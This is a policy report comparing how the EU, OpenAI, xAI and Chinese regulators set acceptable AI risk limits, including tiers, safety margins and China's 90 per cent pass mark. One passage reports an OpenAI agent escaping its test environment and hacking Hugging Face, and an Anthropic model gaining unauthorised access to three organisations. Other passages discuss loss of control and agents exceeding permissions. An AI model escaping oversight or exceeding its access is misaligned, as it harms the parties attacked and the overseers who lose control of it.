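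An acceptable failure rate is also the wrong kind of limit for many rights. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, where the law permits interference under certain conditions. For an absolute right, such as freedom from torture, the law already sets the limit at zero. For a qualified right, such as privacy, a court asks whether an interference has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. A company that unlawfully reads the messages of one customer in 10,000 cannot defend itself by pointing to the 9,999 whose messages it did not read. ELOT's *prEN 18286*, the earlier draft of the quality management standard, describes fundamental rights as "universal legal guarantees", which is hard to reconcile with an acceptable failure rate. It refers readers to prEN 18228 for the scope and strength of those rights.

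But providers still need rates, because some violations only show up in statistics. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 urgent patients don't speak the local language. Alder's system misses 16 of them and only 4 of the other 1,800. Birch's misses 12 of the 200 and 88 of the rest. Alder has the stricter limit and misses far fewer patients overall, yet its system is more dangerous for patients who don't speak the language, missing 8 per cent of them against Birch's 6 per cent. A single criterion for missed cases would hide this, so a second would be needed for the gap between groups, and someone would have to decide how large a gap to allow. Orwat and colleagues' objection applies to that decision, because no measurement can show how much discrimination is tolerable.

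*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes an indirect assessment, which estimates the risk of breaching specific legal obligations, and argues that the effect on rights can also be assessed directly with a suitable approach to legal risk. The indirect assessment is easier to audit. For Alder, it would mean checking compliance with laws on discrimination and data protection. It works less well for harms that no specific law yet covers, which new technology may cause.

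The draft also distinguishes rights that private companies have an enhanced duty to protect from rights that only states are legally responsible for protecting. If the acceptability criteria depend on this distinction, a company that sells software to the police might set a looser limit on risks to a right that binds the police but not the company, even though the effect on the person under investigation would be the same.

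Ho-Dac (*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) pointed out that the proposed Act and the draft standardisation request linked standards to fundamental rights without explaining how the two relate. JTC 21 tries to explain this relationship in Annex C. Assessment bodies will need an explanation because, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which cites the JRC, no other standards under the EU's general framework for product law have to integrate fundamental rights in this way.

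### Should providers set the limit?

The best argument for letting providers set limits is that a uniform limit can do harm. If the EU banned triage software that misses more than 1 per cent of urgent cases, it would keep Birch's product off the market. A hospital whose nurses miss 6 per cent would then miss 120 people a year, instead of the 100 it would miss with Birch's software. The right limit also depends on how ill the patients are, how many staff are available and what happens after a mistake. Providers often know best how their systems fail. A fixed limit can also become outdated, and one that made sense in 2026 could be far too loose two years later.

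Another argument for the draft's restraint is democratic. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy or expertise to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, since people from the technology industry dominate them and few members have experience with human rights. If they are right, JTC 21 was correct not to choose a figure. But this leaves the decision to the provider, which has even less legitimacy and a direct financial interest in the answer.

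Fraser and Bello y Villarino illustrate the effect of that interest with Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept from AI. They note that its previous level may have been too cautious for the public good, but that its stated reason for the change was competition with OpenAI. A provider can also influence the result through its choice of comparison. Birch's system compares well with nurses but badly with Alder's system, so Birch will naturally prefer the comparison with nurses. That comparison is fair for a hospital that would otherwise use nurses alone, but misleading for one that could buy Alder's system. A regulator that sees the results of every triage product can judge whether the comparison is fair much better than Birch can.

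For physical harms such as missed emergencies, the argument that the better-informed party should decide how much risk is acceptable partly favours regulators, because providers understand their own systems but no single provider sees the whole market. The case for letting providers decide is weaker still for discrimination and privacy, because expertise in machine learning gives a company no special insight into how much unfairness applicants or patients should have to accept.

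Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommend that regulators with political legitimacy give more guidance and that affected groups have real influence. The Act allows both. The Commission must issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and these could include a maximum rate of missed cases for emergency triage, with an exception where a hospital's only alternative is worse. The maximum would not bind courts, but Birch would have to explain to an assessor why it had chosen 5 per cent. Such a limit would be compatible with the draft standard, which expressly allows other standards or regulations to require specific methods for particular systems.

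## Who sets the risk limits for general-purpose AI models in the EU?

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models set their own risk limits under the EU's code of practice. Neither the Code nor the AI Act contains any limits. Providers can use the Code in place of harmonised standards, which the Commission has not requested for general-purpose models. The Code requires developers to hold back any model that exceeds their limits and to justify those limits to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office can challenge the limits.

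### Which models the duty covers

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act defines systemic risk as risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

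Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs, a tenth of Korea's threshold. Providers can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its impact or capabilities are equivalent, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 mostly deal with who is covered, and none of their sections is about acceptable risk. They explain what counts as a general-purpose model, who its provider is, when open-source models are exempt and how to count training compute. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Researchers at Korea's AI Safety Institute translated the guidelines in a guide for Korean companies, *Guidebook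 to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Chio, Song and colleagues).

### What the Code fixes and what developers fill in

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, and published it on 10 July 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most capable models and contains ten commitments. Each company that signs must write a framework explaining how it manages systemic risk, and then apply that framework to each model.

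| Step | Fixed by the Code | Filled in by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Any further risks, and the scenarios for each risk |
| Analyse risks | State-of-the-art tests and an estimate of probability and severity | Which tests to run, and whether the estimate is a number or a word such as "moderate" |
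| Set criteria | Measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one that the model has not reached | Where each tier begins and what makes its risk acceptable |
| Add a safety margin | Allowance for later improvements, weak tests and failing safeguards | The size of the margin |
| Decide whether to proceed | No further development, release or use unless the risks are acceptable | The judgement that they are |
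| Report | A justification, all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test | The reasoning |

The Code sets numerical requirements for security and incident reporting, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of a biological attack. Developers must protect their models from thieves comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten.

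The developer's choice of safety margin affects when it must act on a risk. Suppose a company decides that a score of 60 on a virology test marks the start of a dangerous tier. Its earlier models gained up to 8 points after release as users found better ways to prompt them, and repeated runs of the test vary by 3 points. To cover both, the company would have to act at 49. Another company could use the same test and threshold, assume no later gains and act at 57. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin, so the AI Office could object to the second company's choice, but it would have to argue that the margin was too small to be appropriate.

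Some requirements for general-purpose AI models are stricter than those for high-risk systems. Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond accepted good practice, so a developer can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one.

If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, its developer can skip some duties, such as publishing a summary of their report. A model released before the Code's publication can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This treats the risk from models already on the market in July 2025 as broadly acceptable. Newer models need a full assessment before they can become references, which should stop the accepted level of risk from rising with each release.

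CSET points out that developers choose how much risk to accept but must fix their criteria in advance, so they can't adjust them just before a release. This protection is limited because developers can update their frameworks if they record the reasons and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. They must confirm the framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore exceed its own limit in March, loosen it in April and release the model in May. The AI Office would see the change and could ask for a better explanation, but the company wouldn't need the Office's approval first.

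The AI Office doesn't approve the release either. It normally receives the model report by the release date, but it can allow a company acting in good faith to send the full version up to 15 business days later. The public may then have been using the model for three weeks before officials read all the test results. A company given this extra time must still immediately send its reasons for going ahead with the release.

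### How the acceptance criteria changed

An earlier draft of the Code came closer to requiring a stopping point. According to the legal information service Lexis+, the draft current in spring 2025 asked developers to sort risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers and define when mitigation makes a risk acceptable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, accordingly began an early template for company frameworks with "known unacceptable risks".

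According to the introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a last round of drafting would bring further improvements. The final text requires the developer to define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, but doesn't require the developer to call any tier unacceptable.

If a company has three tiers and its new model reaches the third, the final wording requires it to define a fourth that the model has not reached. The company can still release the model if it judges that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. It can therefore keep adding higher tiers as its models reach the existing ones.

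The new wording has a reasonable defence, since a model's risk depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities. A model that could help build a weapon may be safe enough if only a few vetted laboratories can use it, and calling that ability unacceptable in all circumstances would rule this out. But the final Code did not keep a duty to name some level of remaining risk that no safeguard or benefit would justify, though it could have.

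### Tracing one biological limit

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices fit the EU Code and California's law on advanced AI. It is also the public summary of the longer framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office. Readers can use it to trace the limit on biological misuse from the Code to the company's tests.

The Code describes the risk as enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". OpenAI uses almost the same words and divides the risk into three tiers. A tier 1 model offers little beyond public information, or gives experts minor help. Tier 2 begins when a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous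 new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

Tier 2 is more precise than the Code because it defines novices as people with a basic relevant technical background and compares the model with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline from shifting as competing models improve.

The tier matches the "High" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company adopted in April 2025, three months before the Code was published. In this case, the Code gave an existing company limit a role in EU regulation.

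OpenAI checks whether a model has reached tier 2 by running tests that stand in for the real danger. It has decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached that tier, but the public framework doesn't name the tests or give the scores. OpenAI also uses other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and the final decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

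The missing figures matter because developers need them to interpret test results. Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless practice task with the tools available in 2021, and another 100 can also use the model. Ten people in the first group succeed, and 16 in the second. The model seems to raise the success rate by 6 percentage points, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 15 points. OpenAI has dealt with part of this problem through a safety margin, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. But it can't rule out "meaningful" assistance without first deciding how large an increase counts as meaningful, such as 5 points or 20.

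Reaching tier 2 also doesn't block a release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may deploy a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk, and a group of its own leaders recommends which safeguards to require. The tier therefore determines when OpenAI needs stronger protection, but how much risk may remain depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. The AI Office can probably learn more than the public about where the limit lies, because it receives the unredacted framework and the test results.

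### Gaps in the published frameworks

The Code requires measurable tiers for its four compulsory risks, one of which is harmful manipulation, such as large campaigns to influence an election. OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for this risk. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but OpenAI does not seem to meet this part of the Code unless its unpublished framework contains such tiers.

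xAI, the developer of the Grok models, gives even less detail. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), reviewers noted that the company's framework at the time allowed the expected benefits of a release to outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. In its newer framework, xAI (2026) adopts the Code's rule that it will proceed only if the risks are acceptable. This is a stricter promise, but it is harder to check. The framework that xAI (2025) published the previous August was meant to set out "quantitative thresholds", whereas the sections on assessing and accepting risk in the new one contain no figures.

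Those sections mention "risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but don't describe any. The sentence that mentions them and the one before it also appear word for word in the framework OpenAI had published a month earlier. Two companies can therefore use the same wording to describe their decisions and still accept very different levels of risk.

### Who signed and what it does

Chio and colleagues list 27 organisations that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies that probably have no model above the threshold. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

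Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider whose model presents systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But they get no presumption of conformity, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

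Because Meta refused to sign the Code, it must show another way that it meets Article 55. The Code still affects Meta because the Commission uses it when assessing other approaches, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains. A company that refuses to sign therefore avoids the Code's particular procedures but probably still has to explain why its risks are acceptable.

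The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the Code was unfinished in August 2025 or was inadequate. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is adequate, so it would now have to change that assessment to use this power.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The duties took effect for new models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At a press briefing in September, a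 Commission spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

These powers allow the AI Office to dispute a risk limit after a provider has set it. If the office evaluates a model and finds serious evidence of a systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk even if the model is within the provider's own tiers. Doing this well takes technical staff, and the office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

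The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

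Two incidents in the summer have become the first real test of the rules. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report.

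Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty could be that a developer may test a model before placing it on the EU market. The Code is clearer for companies that signed it, because it covers risks during development and treats a serious incident as a possible reason to reconsider whether a model's risks are acceptable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting on the Commission's questions to both companies on 24 November. None of these accounts mentions a fine, a recall or a decision on a company's risk tiers.

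### Should developers set the tiers?

Supporters of the present arrangement can argue that nobody else was able to set tiers in 2025. Samwald and colleagues call finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge", so the case for letting providers of high-risk systems set their own limits applies at least as strongly to general-purpose models. The Code also fits the advice in *From Principles to Rules* to start with principles, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote that paper, helped draft the Code as a vice-chair.

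Martino Lena objects that the AI Office has to enforce the law using definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are their decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. GovAI's report adds that biological evaluations are hard to compare because they use different methods and baselines. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological misuse, and a named response for each capability threshold.

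Misuse is another reason for common limits, though it applies much less to products such as triage software. A hospital that chooses the safer of two triage systems protects its own patients, but an attacker looking for help with a weapon will choose the least careful developer, and the people at risk may never have used any of the models. If four companies block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a fifth company blocks 80 per cent, the public's protection depends largely on the fifth.

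Letting developers set their own risk tiers was probably the only workable way to start, but that is a weak reason to continue indefinitely. The AI Office now receives frameworks and test results from competing companies, so it can compare their limits. It could start by defining "meaningful" assistance to novices for all companies and let developers choose the tests. It could also publish the limit but keep the test questions secret, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.

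The European Commission has started to add detail beneath the Code, but on responsibility for risk rather than risk limits. Its October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets the commitment on who inside a company oversees, manages, monitors and checks systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities. Clear responsibility makes it easier to find out who accepted a risk, but the person responsible still needs a limit to apply. According to GovAI, some of its own recommendations would require new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

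## How did China get from general duties to numerical pass marks?

China sets a numerical limit where Korea and the EU leave the choice to companies. Under its national standard for generative AI, at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. No Chinese law or regulation contains this figure. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, first proposed it in October 2023, and the national standard is formally voluntary. The figure has force because the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, assesses public AI services before they launch.

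### General laws and interim measures

China regulates AI mostly through departmental rules for particular uses, which rest on general laws about cybersecurity, data security and personal information. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西, 2026) traces these rules from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to chatbots that imitate human companions in 2026. The 2022 rules required companies to assess and file algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators later applied the same method to generative AI.

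Since 1 January 2026, Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law has committed the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives companies no testable duties. Its main effect is probably to give regulators a firmer statutory basis for what they were already doing.

The Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, set out the duties on companies. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "socialist core values", take "effective measures" against discrimination and improve the "accuracy and reliability" of what their models generate. Article 17 requires a safety assessment of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise society. It refers only to "relevant national provisions" for how to do the assessment, and TC260 supplied the method.

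The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The table matches the main duties in the Measures to clauses in an English translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

| Duty in the Interim Measures | Clause of the standard | What the clause adds |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold "socialist core values" and generate no banned content (Art. 4(1)) | 5.2(a), A.1 | Eight risks that count towards the 90 per cent |
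| Take "effective measures" against discrimination (Art. 4(2)) | 5.2(a), A.2 | Nine more risks |
| Respect intellectual property and business ethics (Art. 4(3)) | 4.2.2, 5.2(a), A.3 | Five more risks, a person in charge and a complaints channel |
| Respect other people's lawful rights (Art. 4(4)) | 5.2(a), A.4 | Seven more risks, including harm to health and privacy |
| Improve "accuracy and reliability" (Art. 4(5)) | 5.2(b) and (c), A.5 | Technical measures, and two risks for sensitive services such as medical information |
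| Use training data from lawful sources (Art. 7) | 4.1, 4.2 | No source with more than 5 per cent illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Set clear rules for labelling training data (Art. 8) | 4.3 | Trained staff, with different people doing and reviewing the work |
| Keep minors from relying on the service too much (Art. 10) | 6.1(c) | Controls for guardians, such as time limits |
| Provide a "safe, stable and continuous" service (Art. 13) | 6.6 | Backups and recovery plans |
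| Stop illegal content and correct the model (Art. 14) | 5.3(b), 6.5 | Monitoring, retraining and suspension of users |
| Handle complaints (Art. 15) | 6.4 | At least one channel and a time limit for replies |

The five parts of Article 4 became the five groups of risks in Appendix A, often in nearly the same words. Article 4 names eight grounds of discrimination, from ethnicity to health, and the appendix lists the same eight plus a ninth category for any other kind. So the government had already decided which harms to cover, and TC260 decided how to measure them and how many bad answers to allow. TC260's decisions involved most of the value judgement about acceptable risk.

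Most of the other clauses are process requirements. A provider must have a recovery plan, for example, but the standard doesn't specify how quickly the service must recover. For general accuracy, the provider must use technical measures to reduce errors, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. The figures mostly concern content the state prohibits or discourages.

### Four versions in eighteen months

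The requirements went through four published versions. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) came out two months after the Measures took effect. In February 2024, TC260 issued the finished text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), as a technical document, which ranks below a national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a draft national standard, followed in May, and the two agencies issued the final version on 25 April 2025.

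| Subject | October 2023 draft | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft | April 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to filing | Assess every item before applying | Submit an assessment report | None | Introduction mentions support for filing |
| 90 per cent pass mark | Requirement | Requirement | Reference appendix | Requirement, with the test method in a reference appendix |
| Models from other companies | Only filed models | Only filed models | No rule | No rule |
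| Errors in answers | None allowed | Reduce them | Reduce them | Reduce them |
| Deception, self-replication, weapons | No rule | Pay attention and be cautious | No rule | No rule |
| Supply of chips and software | No rule | Assess its security | Assess its security | No rule |
| Users who enter banned content | No rule | Suspend after three times in a row or five in a day | Suspend after a number the provider sets | Suspend after a number the provider sets |

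The main figures are the same in every version. A provider must reject a data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or unhealthy. When 4,000 items of training data are checked manually, at least 96 per cent must pass, and when a tenth of the data is checked automatically, at least 98 per cent must pass. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The 90 per cent pass mark did not change between October 2023 and April 2025, although models improved a great deal, and none of the four texts gives a reason for choosing it.

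TC260 did soften the requirements that accompanied the numerical pass marks. Its first draft said that answers "shall not contain erroneous content", a standard no chatbot could meet. By February 2024, providers only had to reduce errors. The committee also dropped a duty to file again after major updates, and instead required providers to arrange a new assessment themselves. It replaced limits on how often and how long minors could use a service with a general duty to let guardians set controls.

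The May 2024 draft would have weakened the pass marks much more. It moved the 90 per cent figure into an appendix "for reference", along with the checks on training data and the refusal rates. A provider could arguably have conformed to that draft without meeting any pass mark for its model's answers. The final standard returned the 90 per cent figure to the requirements, in clause 5.2(a), so a model that scores 88 per cent doesn't conform. The refusal rates and the 96 and 98 per cent marks for training data are still in the reference appendix, although that appendix treats any missed figure as non-compliance.

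Under rules added in the final version, providers must also look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and install a security module when a model runs on a user's own device. The tests must cover every language the service supports, which makes it harder for a model that is safe only in Chinese to pass.

The February 2024 document was the only version to mention the dangers that dominate the EU's code of practice. It required providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on malware and on biological and chemical weapons. TC260 attached no test to this paragraph, which may be why the national standard left it out. The current list of 31 risks does not mention weapons or loss of control. Instructions for making a weapon might count as "other content prohibited by laws", but a test of sampled answers would miss a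 model's ability to escape human control, because that ability is not a property of a single answer.

### Going through a filing

A hypothetical company in Hangzhou has trained its own chatbot and wants to open it to the public. Because it uses its own model, it needs a national filing, which it applies for through the local cyberspace office. If it had built the chatbot on another company's filed model, it would only have to register with that office.

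The company first assesses its own service or pays an outside agency to do it. The February 2024 document explains this step in the most detail. For each provision, the assessor records whether the service conforms, doesn't conform or falls outside the provision, and attaches evidence. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the people responsible for the safety assessment and its legal part.

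Failing a provision does not automatically end the application. The company can prove that a different measure achieves the same effect, or describe how it plans to comply later. The report then concludes overall that the service "partially" meets the requirements. The document doesn't specify whether that is good enough, so the regulator decides.

The company then submits the report and its supporting material. The local office examines them and tests the chatbot. If satisfied, it forwards the application to the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews and tests the chatbot again before approving the filing. The regulators do not seem to publish their own test questions or the number of bad answers they accept, so a company that scores 93 per cent on its own questions could still fail the regulators' tests.

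This procedure makes a voluntary standard hard to ignore. The Standardisation Law only encourages companies to adopt recommended standards, but the Measures make the safety assessment compulsory, and one of the standard's stated purposes is to support filing and testing. A company that prefers another method has to persuade officials who use the standard as their reference, and it can't open its service in the meantime.

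GB/T 45654 has no equivalent to the EU's presumption of conformity. A service can be kept off the market for missing the pass mark, and it has no right to approval even if it meets it. The duties in the Measures still apply, so a service with a filing can be in breach if it produces banned content.

### More than 1,200 filings

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a national filing and 955 applications a local registration, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Providers must display the name and filing or registration number of the model they use. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. The regulator therefore approved 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025.

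The pace of filings has also risen within the year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 new filings in January and February and 133 in September and October. The later figure is about three per working day, and one national regulator must approve them all. Officials may run many tests in parallel, but they probably can't examine each service for long. The announcements don't include how many applications were refused, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rate.

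The police have found weaknesses in services that passed. During 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security had local police inspect filed and registered models and services. *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports the bureau's finding that most operators were still concentrating on making models "say fewer wrong things". Most could not verifiably control how their outputs and data moved and what people used them for. Some had bought security equipment and left it unused, or had written procedures that nobody followed.

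The bureau concluded that filing "is an admission procedure, not proof of safety", and that a company using a filed model must still assess its own service. The pattern it found is unsurprising, because the most prominent figure in the standard counts bad answers, which gives companies good reason to spend their safety budgets on reducing them.

CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which introduces the translated standard, calls it unclear whether the standard's stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. That doubt applies mainly after approval, since until then the regulator can withhold the filing. After approval, the standard relies on the provider to reassess its own model after each important update, and a company in a hurry may decide that an update isn't important.

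### A mandatory standard for labels

For labelling AI-generated content, China instead used a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025 together with departmental rules on labelling. Under the Standardisation Law, companies must comply with mandatory standards whether or not they need a filing. GB/T 45654 sets no labelling method and refers providers to the national rules and standards.

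The labelling standard requires visible labels for users and hidden ones in a file's metadata, the information stored with the file. The text of a visible image label must be at least 5 per cent as high as the image's shorter side, or 50 pixels on an image of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels. A video label must stay visible for at least two seconds. Anyone can check a label's size and duration without test questions or a judgement about whether an answer is harmful.

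Labels also need a common format more than safety tests do. A video platform has to recognise hidden labels from hundreds of AI companies, which is impractical if each company uses its own format. But two chatbots can be equally safe even if their developers tested them differently. This may explain why the authorities made only the labelling method mandatory.

A voluntary pass mark has another advantage for the government. The Measures prohibit certain content outright, and a mandatory standard with a 90 per cent pass mark would come close to officially allowing that content in one answer in ten. Putting the figure in a recommended standard lets the regulator use it to screen services while the prohibition formally remains absolute.

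The public therefore gets a weaker guarantee about dangerous answers than about label size. A company that makes its labels too small breaks a mandatory standard. If its model's score falls from 92 to 85 per cent after an update, the company no longer conforms to a recommended standard, and a regulator would normally have to rely on the Measures to act against it.

### The governance framework and AI agents

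TC260 covers broader dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance. Version 2.0, from September 2025, included preventing loss of control among its principles. It proposed grading risks by where an AI system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is used. These factors can help an authority decide which systems need more attention, but the framework set no pass mark for any grade.

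TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced it a year later. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and asks whether its development will exceed human foresight and control. The committee prepared the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to 每日经济新闻's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026). So the concern about loss of control that TC260 left out of the national standard remains part of official policy.

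The new framework again has an appendix on grading risks, and another on managing the risks of AI agents. The grading appendix is only about three pages long and covers "principles", so it is unlikely to contain detailed limits for different uses. Even if it does, companies have no legal duty to meet them. The framework also describes promoting innovation as the first priority, which makes strict limits less likely.

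Agents may get binding requirements sooner. In July 2026, Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) reported that the Standardization Administration had approved work on a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents offered to the public. The project covers information leaks, agents that exceed their permissions, tool misuse and departures from the user's intent. It is supposed to turn general safety "red lines" into requirements that testers can check, and to provide a legal basis for market access.

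This would be a significant change because China would be using a mandatory standard for safety itself as well as for labels. The drafters do not seem to have published a text as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the standard will contain pass marks. Pass marks would also be harder to design for agents. Few people would call an agent safe if it completed 99 tasks properly and emptied a user's bank account on the hundredth, even though its success rate would be 99 per cent.

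Other work from 2026 is less likely to limit risk directly. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) describes seven national standards for how agents identify themselves, find one another, cooperate and use outside tools. These standards could help investigators trace which agent caused an accident, but they mainly serve to make agents compatible.

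The authorities have also begun building a safety benchmark for large models, a common set of tests for problems such as data leaks and invented facts, as Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Regulators could then compare models on the same questions, which they cannot do when each company assesses itself with its own. The benchmark would limit risk only if someone also set a pass mark and decided what happens to a model that falls short.

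## What does China's 90 per cent pass mark measure, and what does it let through?

China's 90 per cent pass mark measures how often a model avoids 31 kinds of forbidden or harmful content when it answers questions that its own provider has chosen. The test screens out models that often produce such content, but because the mark applies to the average, a model can fail every question about one kind of risk and still pass. The test also does not measure whether a model would help with a cyberattack or escape human control.

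### The test and its figures

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets separate figures for training data, answers and refusals.

| What the provider checks | Sample | Pass mark | Where the pass mark stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Body, clause 4.1.1 |
| Filtered training data, read by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% clean | Appendix B |
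| Filtered training data, checked by software | At least a tenth of each type | At least 98% clean | Appendix B |
| Answers, judged by people | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | Body, clause 5.2(a) |
| Answers, judged by software | At least 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | Body, clause 5.2(a) |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused | Appendix B |
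| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused | Appendix B |

The list of 31 risks and the rules for the question bank are in appendices marked "for reference", so a provider could argue that a different test also shows a 90 per cent rate. It would still have to convince the regulator.

A model that refused every question would produce no forbidden content, so the standard also limits refusals. The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", subjects that a nervous company might otherwise make its model avoid. The check uses only 300 questions, so it is fairly rough. A model that wrongly refuses 7 per cent of acceptable questions would still pass about one time in ten.

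The pass marks for training data let a lot through, even though they sound strict. A filtered collection of one billion documents that is exactly 96 per cent clean still contains 40 million that are not clean. The mark for checks by software is higher, probably because keyword lists miss problems that a human reader would notice.

### How often a model passes

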